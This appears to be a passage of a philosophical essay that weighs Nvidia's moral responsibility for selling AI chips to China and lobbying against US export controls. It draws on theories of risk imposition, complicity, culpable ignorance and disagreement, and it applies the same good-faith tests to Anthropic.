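Several philosophers think that imposing a risk on people can wrong them. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that it can wrong even people who are never harmed, because it takes safe options away from them. If someone sets traps along a path, walkers can no longer use it safely, whether or not anyone steps in a trap. Sven Ove Hansson, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. An absolute right would forbid driving, so Hansson allows exceptions where the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the people exposed. Driving can qualify because most people gain from having roads, even though drivers endanger one another.

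On this approach, critics of Nvidia don't need to identify a guilty developer. A landlord who hands out copies of the tenants' keys puts the tenants at risk, even if no burglar comes and nobody could say who it would be. Selling powerful chips to developers who might lose control of a model could be wrong for the same reason, if it adds to the danger.

Nvidia could appeal to Hansson's exception in its defence. People everywhere might benefit from AI, for instance through new medicines, and so gain from a system in which companies sell chips widely. But someone in Kenya exposed to the risk has no say in American licensing, and may gain far less than Nvidia's shareholders. It is hard to call that system fair without much better evidence about who benefits. The defence would also have to cover chip sales to American developers, who expose the same people to risk, as noted in the consistency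 objection.

Lobbying is one step further from the risk than selling. If selling the chips is like handing out the keys, lobbying is like persuading the building's manager to abolish the rule against copying them. The persuasion doesn't put anyone at risk until the manager agrees. Oberdiek and Hansson therefore help critics explain what is wrong with the sale more than what is wrong with the lobbying before it.

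### How lobbying differs from selling

Lobbying works through the choices of legislators and officials, just as a sale works through the choices of the buyer, who decides what to do with the chips. Those choices don't necessarily break the connection between the lobbyist or seller and the result. Moore lists among the bad arguments about accomplices the claim that an accomplice can't be a cause because the principal chose freely. Blomberg argues that, at least in some cases, one person can be responsible for another's action in the same sense as for the results of his own. He may then have to justify that action, as the person who took it does.

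The more important difference is that weighing public risks is part of an official's job. A company may reasonably argue its own side and leave the official to hear the others, much as a defence lawyer leaves the verdict to the jury. That excuse is good only if officials do hear the other side and the company tells them the truth. A lobbyist who gets a decision by deceiving or threatening an official is much more responsible for it than one who makes an honest argument the official could have rejected.

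The First Amendment also protects lobbying through the right to petition the government, which American courts have read broadly. In the 1950s, railroad companies ran a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, partly through groups that only looked independent. The railroads persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the campaign did not break antitrust law, even though the railroads wanted to hurt a competitor and had misled the public.

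The freedom to petition is a good reason for the government not to punish Nvidia for lobbying, but it doesn't make the lobbying blameless, just as freedom of speech doesn't excuse a lie. This freedom also gives critics a reason to be careful, because if the public treats all corporate opposition to a safety rule as complicity, it will hear fewer warnings about bad rules.

In some ways lobbying is worse than selling. A single sale affects a limited number of chips, while a change in the rules lets every chipmaker sell, possibly for years. Lobbying also weakens a company's usual defence for selling with a licence, which is that the government considered the risk and approved. Nvidia can make this defence much less convincingly for the H200, because it spent months urging the government to approve.

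### Nvidia's lobbying record

By September 2025, Nvidia was arguing against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. The Senate passed the act in October as part of its defence bill. On 3 December, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept it out of the final version.

Huang, who called the decision "wise", was in Washington that same day, meeting President Trump and then the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Bloomberg reported the removal by lunchtime in Washington, so lawmakers had probably made up their minds before Huang arrived, although TechRadar places the removal shortly after the meeting with Trump, as if it were the result. If Nvidia changed the outcome, it did so mainly in the preceding months.

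Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped the meeting with Huang and told reporters that Huang was not an "objective, credible source" on sales to China, according to Brown. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, attended and called the discussion healthy. Democrats could not attend. Congress had also heard the other side from Amazon and Microsoft, which both buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips and had backed the act.

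Huang and Trump discussed export controls on 3 December, and Huang told reporters that Nvidia could no longer sell China chips with reduced performance. "They won't accept that," he said. On 8 December, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a chip that Nvidia had not weakened for China. Nvidia got the market it wanted, but the January rule attached conditions. Besides the 25% fee, they included a 50% cap on volume, third-party testing and customer checks, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

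Nvidia also worked through the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). On 1 December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. Teter had long been on the SIA's board and helped direct its lobbying. Three sources said he spoke to top officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day.

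The $10.5 million is much more than the SIA spent in 2025. Revolving Door Project's *Jensen Huang*, a watchdog group's profile, gives these figures for federal lobbying:

| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.97 million | $1.29 million |
| SIA | $1.82 million | $0.45 million |

These amounts add up to about $8.5 million, so the CBS figure probably covers a longer period or more groups. Some of the money went to lobbying on other subjects, such as energy policy. Turner (2026) retells the CBS investigation in *Brian Mast* and says that the SIA's 2025 spending was the largest in its history and that Nvidia's team of lobbyists grew from 4 in 2022 to 34.

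These amounts are small by corporate standards. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) reports that technology companies spent $109 million on lobbying, of which Nvidia's $5 million was less than a twentieth. Nvidia takes in $5 million of revenue about every six minutes at the rate of its latest quarter. Its access to the president and the Commerce Secretary was probably worth far more than any influence it could buy.

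Nvidia's policy on political activity says that belonging to a trade association, or even sitting on its board, does not mean the company agrees with the association's positions. This is fair for an ordinary member, but it would be a poor defence for Nvidia if CBS's sources are right that Teter, its top lawyer, was helping to decide what the SIA lobbied for. A former SIA official said that Teter had co-opted the group, and others said he had "steamrolled" policymakers, according to Turner. These accounts are mostly anonymous, and some may come from people who lost arguments with him. Other chipmakers on the board also had reasons to want sales to China.

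In 2026 Nvidia turned its lobbying to the three bills attached to the defence bill. Mills, citing Politico, reported at the end of September that Nvidia and AMD had stepped up contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials to get the administration to press lawmakers to remove or soften the AI OVERWATCH Act and change the Chip Security Act. The companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip industry. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended the state dinner for Xi Jinping a week before, and Huang was due back at the White House on 29 September to meet Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson.

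Lawmakers and advocates quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) said the November scandal over Huang made the bills more likely to pass. The lobbying campaign seems to have failed to block any of the three. It may have softened their terms, but there is no good evidence that it did.

### How much difference the lobbying made

The counterfactual difference is how much the outcome would have changed if Nvidia had not lobbied. For the GAIN AI Act, it may have been small, because the White House also opposed the measure, and that might have been enough to keep it out of the bill. But Nvidia had been lobbying the White House too, so some of the administration's opposition may have resulted from that lobbying.

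The H200 approval is a stronger case. Five days after he and Huang talked about export controls, Trump allowed the kind of chip Huang had asked for. Later events also show Huang's standing with the president. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive in November 2026, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported that Trump posted during the December hearing that Huang should be allowed to carry on with his work if the investigation found nothing important.

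But Trump had other reasons to approve the sales. He had already taken a share of the revenue from the H20, he wanted better trade relations with Xi, and some of his advisers believed that America gains when other countries depend on its technology. He could have approved the sales without Nvidia's lobbying, but that seems considerably less likely.

The effect also depends on how many chips reached Chinese developers. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had about 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips. The table shows how much various numbers of H200-class chips would add to that, and how far they would shorten the American lead by the rough conversion used earlier:

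| H200-class chips | Number | Addition to Chinese compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In mainland China by November 2026 | 40,000 | 2% | 5 days |
| Also counting those held in Hong Kong | 640,000 | 32% | 2.4 months |
| Approved by Washington by May 2026 | 880,000 | 44% | 3.2 months |
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million | 170% | 8.6 months |

These estimates are probably too high. China's other compute grew during 2026, so the same chips added proportionally less by the end of the year, and the conversion has overstated the lag in models about twofold. The chips in Hong Kong might therefore shorten the American lead by about a month. If American developers spent a quarter of their lead on safety, they would lose about a week of safety work.

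Lobbying caused only part of this effect. If the approval had a 30% chance without Nvidia's lobbying and a 70% chance with it (these numbers are invented), lobbying would account on average for 40% of the effect, or 2 of the 5 days so far. The effect of Nvidia's other victory, the defeat of the GAIN AI Act, can't be added to this, because the Act might have blocked many of the same H200 sales while chips were short in America.

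The effect so far has been small mostly because of Beijing. Nvidia and AMD asked to send China 85 times as many chips as had reached the mainland by November, and Nvidia deserves little credit for China's decision to keep them out. Whether that decision reduces Nvidia's blame depends on whether an accomplice is responsible for what happened or for what could have been expected to happen.

### If the controls do reduce risk

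The table below assumes that the controls reduce the risk of catastrophe, that weakening them was wrong and that Nvidia knew or should have known this:

| Account | GAIN AI Act dropped | H200 sales approved | 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Complicit, even if others would have succeeded without Nvidia | Complicit | Complicit at most in an attempt |
| Gardner | Complicit only if Nvidia influenced the outcome | Complicit, if Nvidia influenced Trump | Not complicit if it changed nothing |
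| Lepora and Goodin | Some blame | More blame | Some blame, for what it might have done |
| UN Guiding Principles | May have contributed | Probably contributed | Should have considered the possible harm |
| Oberdiek and Hansson | Helped to keep a protection from being added | Helped to expose people to risk | Tried to prevent new protections |

Kutz's account gives the strongest grounds for criticizing Nvidia's use of trade associations. The SIA, AMD and Nvidia worked towards the same result, so Nvidia could not escape responsibility by pointing out that the others would have succeeded without it. Their shared project was to sell chips, and none of them wanted reckless AI development, but Kutz would still hold them responsible for a harm they caused together. It is less clear that they share responsibility for what a Chinese developer later does with the chips, because a supplier who takes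 a customer's money has not necessarily joined the customer's project. Kutz himself treats people who merely supply a wrongdoer as a harder case.

On Gardner's account, Nvidia's blame depends on events outside its control. If Trump had already decided to approve the H200, Nvidia was not complicit in that decision, however hard it lobbied. If Beijing never lets in the chips from Hong Kong, Nvidia will have contributed very little to any wrong by a developer in mainland China. A company that lobbies against a useful safeguard and fails may still deserve criticism for trying, but on this account it would not be complicit.

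Lepora and Goodin count what a contribution might have done, which suits a risk better. Nvidia doesn't appear to share anyone's wish to build unsafe AI, so the second half of their formula is close to zero. The first half multiplies a small contribution by an enormous harm. Suppose the H200 sales raised the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a million. The expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths, and nobody would call that negligible if a factory owner lobbied for the right to cause it. The one in a million is invented, and nobody can measure the real figure. If the sales lowered the risk instead, perhaps by improving the prospects of an agreement with China, the same argument would favour Nvidia.

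The formula also makes blame depend on responsibility. In principle, a supplier could greatly affect the chance of catastrophe and bear no blame if it had done everything reasonable to find out and still had no way of knowing.

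## Does doubt about the controls excuse the supplier?

Doubt about whether the controls reduce risk is a good excuse for opposing them only if the supplier has made a fair effort to find out and doesn't think they probably do. Outsiders can't see what Nvidia's executives believe, but Huang has often argued publicly against the controls, with little sign that he checked his arguments. Anthropic gains from the controls, so it should face the same questions.

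### Ignorance that someone could have avoided

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about the ship, but repairs would be expensive. He tells himself that it has survived many storms, and by the time it sails he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because his evidence gave him no right to that belief. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

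In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith separates the failure to find something out from the harm a person later does in ignorance. In one of her examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he hasn't read a recent journal article on the danger. He is plainly to blame for not keeping up, but Smith doubts that he is also to blame for the treatment, since by then he was trying to help. On her view, a chipmaker's executives would be to blame mainly for any decision not to look into the effects of their sales, and their later lobbying of Congress would add little to that blame.

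Gideon Rosen's *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) makes blame much harder to establish. He argues that people who act in ignorance are to blame only if the ignorance is their fault, which means they neglected a duty to inquire. If they didn't realise they were neglecting it, they are to blame only if that ignorance was also their fault, and so on. The chain stops only where someone did what they knew at the time to be wrong. Outsiders rarely know whether there was such a moment, so Rosen thinks they should rarely be confident in blaming anyone. To blame Huang on this account, critics would need something like an email in which he admits that Nvidia ought to study the risk and decides against it.

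William FitzPatrick thinks Rosen is too lenient. His example in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) is Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sees nothing wrong with how he does business. FitzPatrick holds people responsible for ignorance they could reasonably have corrected but didn't because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or contempt for other people's views. Rosen could reply that a man who never realised he should listen to his critics had no reason, as he saw it, to start. That reply is weak for a company like Nvidia, which has faced public criticism on this point for years and can afford any expert it wants.

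### When informed people disagree

Nvidia has a better defence than ignorance, because people who have studied the controls disagree about whether they make a catastrophe less likely. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $43, and the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Thomas Kelly objects that it matters who reasoned better. The friend who added correctly has more reason to stick to her answer, even if she can't prove it to the other.

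Adam Elga points out in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that political disputes are seldom like the dispute over the bill. People who disagree about one political issue usually disagree about many related ones, so neither side regards the other as equally reliable. Amodei and Huang also disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous and whether new laws are needed, so neither has much reason to move toward the other's view.

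None of these philosophers thinks that disagreement lets people choose the answer that suits them. It also matters whether people reached their views independently. For example, fifty Nvidia employees who think the controls backfire may all have got the idea from Huang.

### An invented estimate of the risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controls cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points if the safety case for them is right. If it is wrong, they raise the chance by 0.3 points, perhaps by ruining an agreement with China. Someone who is 60% confident in the safety case should expect the controls to cut the chance by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18 points. Lobbying with a 20% chance of defeating the controls then adds 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036 points of risk, or nearly 3 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

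At other levels of confidence, the same sums give these results:

| Confidence in the safety case | Effect of the controls on risk (points) | Effect of the lobbying on risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.14 | −0.028 |
| 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.10 | +0.020 |
| 60% | −0.18 | +0.036 |
| 80% | −0.34 | +0.068 |

A lobbyist who is less than 37.5% confident in the safety case should expect the lobbying to make people safer. The threshold is under 50% because, in this example, the controls do more good if the safety case is right than harm if it is wrong. A lobbyist who is 45% confident thinks the safety case is probably mistaken, but should still expect the lobbying to add risk. So a company can't excuse its lobbying just by saying that the experts disagree, or even that it finds the sceptics slightly more convincing.

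The table also limits what critics can claim. A critic who is 60% confident can say that Nvidia's lobbying adds to the risk. But if Huang's honest estimate is 20%, he thinks he is reducing the risk, and the critic can't accuse him of knowingly endangering anyone. That accusation requires evidence of what Huang believed, and a charge of culpable ignorance requires evidence that he would have believed something else if he had checked.

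How much harm the controls might do is as uncertain as the 60%. If they would raise the risk by only 0.1 points when the safety case is wrong, the threshold falls to 17%. If they would raise it by 0.8 points, the threshold is 62%, and someone who is 60% confident should welcome the lobbying. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, so neither Nvidia nor its critics can be sure whether the company is adding to the risk.

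The example also shows why it matters to check whether the safety case is right. A company that gives it a 60% chance of being right and lobbies regardless adds 0.036 points of risk. If the company could find out for certain first, and lobbied only if the safety case was wrong, it would reduce risk by 0.024 points on average. No study could provide that certainty, but one that was right four times in five would be good enough. Lobbying only when its result went against the controls would still reduce risk slightly, by 0.007 points on average.

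### May a company fight a rule that might be right?

Joseph Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) sets a stricter standard than these sums. Heath thinks society lets companies compete for profit because competition usually benefits everyone. That justification fails where markets fail, such as when a factory profits by polluting a river that other people use. Companies should therefore not profit from market failures, and one of the duties Heath lists is not to oppose regulation that aims to correct them. The risk of an AI catastrophe is a market failure of this kind, because Nvidia and its customers make money from the chips while most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no part in the sale.

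Read strictly, this would forbid Nvidia from lobbying against the controls even if it thought they were useless. That seems too strong, because a regulation can aim at a real problem and make it worse, and the companies it covers may be the first to notice. A more workable version would let a company argue that a rule fails, as long as the company offers evidence and suggests a better way to deal with the same problem.

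Heath also tells companies not to seek protection from competitors, which could apply to Anthropic. In 2025, Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). If Anthropic supported chip controls mainly to hold back its Chinese rivals, it would be breaking this rule, just as Nvidia might be breaking another of Heath's rules.

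### Four tests of good faith

Good faith means holding a view because of the evidence, after a fair effort to check it, rather than because the view is profitable. Outsiders can look for four signs of it. A company acting in good faith would discuss the danger the measure is meant to reduce as well as its own sales, seek evidence from people it doesn't control, propose another way to reduce the danger, and keep its view when that view stopped being profitable.

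None of these signs is conclusive, since a cynical company can pay for a study and a sincere one can argue badly. The most convincing sign is a company keeping a view that loses it money, but companies seldom face that choice.

### What Huang argues from

Huang argues from Chinese competition as well as from sales. Nolan reports that in spring 2025 Huang warned the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia's absence would not stop demand and that Huawei was building AI data centres in other countries. That May, he told investors on a call that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was closed to American companies. He also said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". Senator Ruben Gallego read that remark back to him in December 2026, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, in the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026).

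Huang made much the same case to House investigators on 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks: "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G". Huawei became a leading supplier of that mobile technology. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang told senators two days later that older American chips should compete abroad if the government allows it.

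These arguments are about American leadership. Right or wrong, they respond to the senators' charge, but they barely address the charge that the sales make a catastrophe more likely. Huang may leave catastrophe out because he thinks its probability is close to zero. If so, his whole position on safety depends on that belief, and he needed to check it more than any other.

Banks thought Huang had changed sides. Huang told the Senate in his written statement that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. This is close to the aim of the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had fought. Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against his bill, then asked, "Now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal.

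The accusation is partly unfair, because Huang was already saying American companies should come first when he attacked the bill in December 2025. But he should then have explained to Banks what was wrong with the bill, and a lapse of memory was not an adequate answer.

Nvidia's sales also raise doubts about the principle that Americans come first. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked why Nvidia had supplied Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, when American buyers wanted the same chips. Bloomberg had reported that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. According to Decoding Fox News, Huang replied that America is a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. That is a true and good reason to sell abroad, but it doesn't explain how Nvidia put American buyers first.

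### What Nvidia checked

Most of the evidence about checking concerns smuggling. Huang used to say he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). He was far less certain under questioning. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complains in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he had 27 days to prepare but could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company or why it had stopped. The committee's Republicans wrote that summary to make him look bad, but he could have supplied the specific facts it lists.

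At the Senate hearing, Huang said Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites, compared the chips there with its shipment records, and found no evidence of diversion. He then said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the media. An inspection of Megaspeed's own data centres can't rule out diversion through companies the inspectors didn't know existed. This makes his earlier certainty look careless, even if Megaspeed diverted nothing.

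The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called this "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). The US Supreme Court said in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that willful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Huang's answers show large gaps in what he knew or remembered, but not that he suspected smuggling and avoided looking. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

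Huang came close to admitting culpable ignorance when he told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". Smith would ask whether he had neglected to look. It's hard to believe that nothing had prompted him to do so, because Nvidia began redesigning its chips around the export rules in 2022 and Huang had spent much of the time since telling politicians how those rules would affect China.

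There is less evidence on whether Nvidia checked how its legal sales affect catastrophic risk. Huang cites no evidence on the subject in his written statement. Nvidia has also reported evidence against his argument. In its August quarterly filing, it said that Chinese restrictions had stopped it from selling all the H200s it had licences for. Huang still warned in December that American restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, although Beijing was already protecting that market. He may have a good answer, for instance that Beijing would relent if Washington became a more reliable supplier, but to present his case fairly he would need to address the problem.

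For much of 2026, Huang also avoided defending his claims in public. Warren invited him to a Senate hearing on AI on 11 June. Huang (2026) replied that he could not attend and offered to host committee members at Nvidia's headquarters. The next month he had a private dinner with Republican senators, which Warren criticised in a statement that the Senate Banking Committee published. Many chief executives avoid hostile hearings, so this is weak evidence about whether he believes his argument. But public questioning is one of the easier ways to find mistakes in an argument, and Huang agreed to it only after the Megaspeed scandal.

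### What Nvidia proposed, and what it stood to gain

Nvidia has proposed an alternative way to deal with smuggling. Its Fleet Intelligence software helps verify where chips are, and on 30 November the company said it would make the software mandatory for cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. This could do part of the job of the Chip Security Act. But the programme covers more than 100,000 chips, which is less than 2% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year, and Huang told senators that some customers and countries may refuse it. The announcement came a day before his House interview, so pressure from Congress probably contributed to it. Tracking chips does not limit what their owners build with them, and Huang's only response to that problem has been his remarks about laboratories pacing themselves or shutting down.

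Huang's willingness to defend chip sales to China that earn Nvidia little is some evidence that he means what he says. H200 shipments there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, and the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. When he defended the sales in front of angry senators in December, he got a good deal of abuse and no immediate profit.

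It isn't strong evidence, because Nvidia could still gain a lot. Huang once said the Chinese market was worth $50 billion, which is about a ninth of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate. If he had made a concession to the senators, he might also have been held to it later. The view would stop being profitable if Nvidia lost all hope of the Chinese market, and that hasn't happened.

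### The same tests for Anthropic

Anthropic, by contrast, stands to gain from the controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using fake accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. In June, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it was valued at nearly $1 trillion, and that valuation depended partly on whether cheaper rivals could catch up. But Anthropic also takes some risk by quarrelling with Nvidia, because it needs Nvidia's chips and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it.

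Anthropic argues from safety more than Nvidia does, but it hasn't always argued that way. Its public case in 2025, as Nolan quotes it, was about "maintaining America's AI dominance", the kind of argument Huang makes. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic added that AI safety could become harder to monitor if China caught up, according to Sherwood News, though The Decoder describes the paper's main concern as authoritarian control of AI. Anthropic's leaders have worried about catastrophe since they founded the company, so they may have chosen the 2025 wording to persuade the Trump administration.

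Anthropic does somewhat better on evidence. The paper uses outside estimates of Huawei's output, and Anthropic was right in 2025 that smuggling was a serious problem, when Nvidia was mocking its examples as "tall tales". But Anthropic overstates its case when it calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese models are close to American ones only because of talent, loopholes and copying. That explanation would let almost any result count as success, since even a narrow gap could be attributed to Chinese companies getting around the controls. The evidence supports only a useful delay of a few months.

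Anthropic does best on alternatives, since it has asked for laws that would restrict its own training runs as well as other companies'. It also gave up some revenue when it stopped serving companies controlled by Chinese owners in September 2025. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The ban also benefits Anthropic by making its models harder to copy.

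The government's June order against two of Anthropic's models tested the company's attitude to an export control that hurt it. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Anthropic complied but sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. The company called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could reveal the same information without any trick. Nvidia similarly argues that China will get chips from Huawei anyway.

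Anthropic had independent support that time from dozens of security executives, who signed a letter calling the disputed ability normal for any model that writes secure code. So it may well have been right, and opposing one export control while supporting another isn't hypocrisy if the two differ. Still, Anthropic quickly found faults in a rule that threatened its own sales, and people who condemn Nvidia for doing the same should take that into account. Anthropic would face a harder test if China offered verified limits on dangerous AI in return for chips. It would then have to choose between the safety argument for controls and the protection that controls give it from competitors.

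### How far to trust people with something to gain

One view is that a stake in the outcome gives a company a stronger duty to check its beliefs, because the stake affects how it reads the evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants, one as plaintiff and one as defendant, read the same file on a road accident and tried to agree on a settlement. 28% of pairs failed to agree when they learned their roles before reading, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. The participants who knew their roles beforehand had apparently read the file in their own favour without meaning to.

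Medicine shows the same pattern, with more money at stake. The review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies sponsored by drug or device makers were about a third more likely to reach conclusions favouring the product. Regulators still use company trials because the companies know most about their drugs, but they require the companies to follow a plan and report the data.

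The opposing view is that legislators who discount everyone with a stake will hear from nobody who understands the industry. After the December hearing, the technology analyst Nick Patience wrote that lawmakers' grasp of the business affects how precise export rules are, and that companies should spend more time explaining how compute is built, sold and resold. This is a fair point, because nearly everyone with detailed knowledge of AI chips makes them, buys them or competes with someone who does. A senator who ignored Nvidia because it has a stake would also have to ignore Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft.

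Amazon's part in the June order shows what would be lost. Its researchers reportedly found the flaw in Anthropic's model and told the White House about it. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also sells rival models, and analysts disagreed about whether it acted out of concern or to hinder a competitor. Its motive doesn't affect whether the flaw was real, and other people could check that by testing the model.

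The two views are compatible if legislators treat a company's opinion differently from evidence that others can check. Banks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Nvidia's resistance to his bill made him very suspicious (*Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition*). But Nvidia would probably have resisted a good bill as well as a bad one, so its resistance is hardly evidence of the bill's quality.

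In the invented example, suppose a senator is 60% confident in the safety case, and the chance that Nvidia would say the controls backfire is 95% if the safety case is wrong and 90% if it is right. Hearing Nvidia say so should lower the senator's confidence only to 59%. Suppose instead that an independent research group has an 80% chance of reaching the same conclusion if the safety case is wrong and a 30% chance if it is right. Its report should lower the senator's confidence from 60% to 36%, which is below the 37.5% at which lobbying against the controls starts to make people safer.

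So a company that sincerely thinks the controls are dangerous has a strong reason to have outsiders check its case, since its own word will persuade almost nobody who is paying attention. Nvidia could let outside researchers study its shipment records and what it knows about how Chinese customers use its chips, and agree in advance to let them publish whatever they find. That would cost very little compared with the sales it hopes to make.
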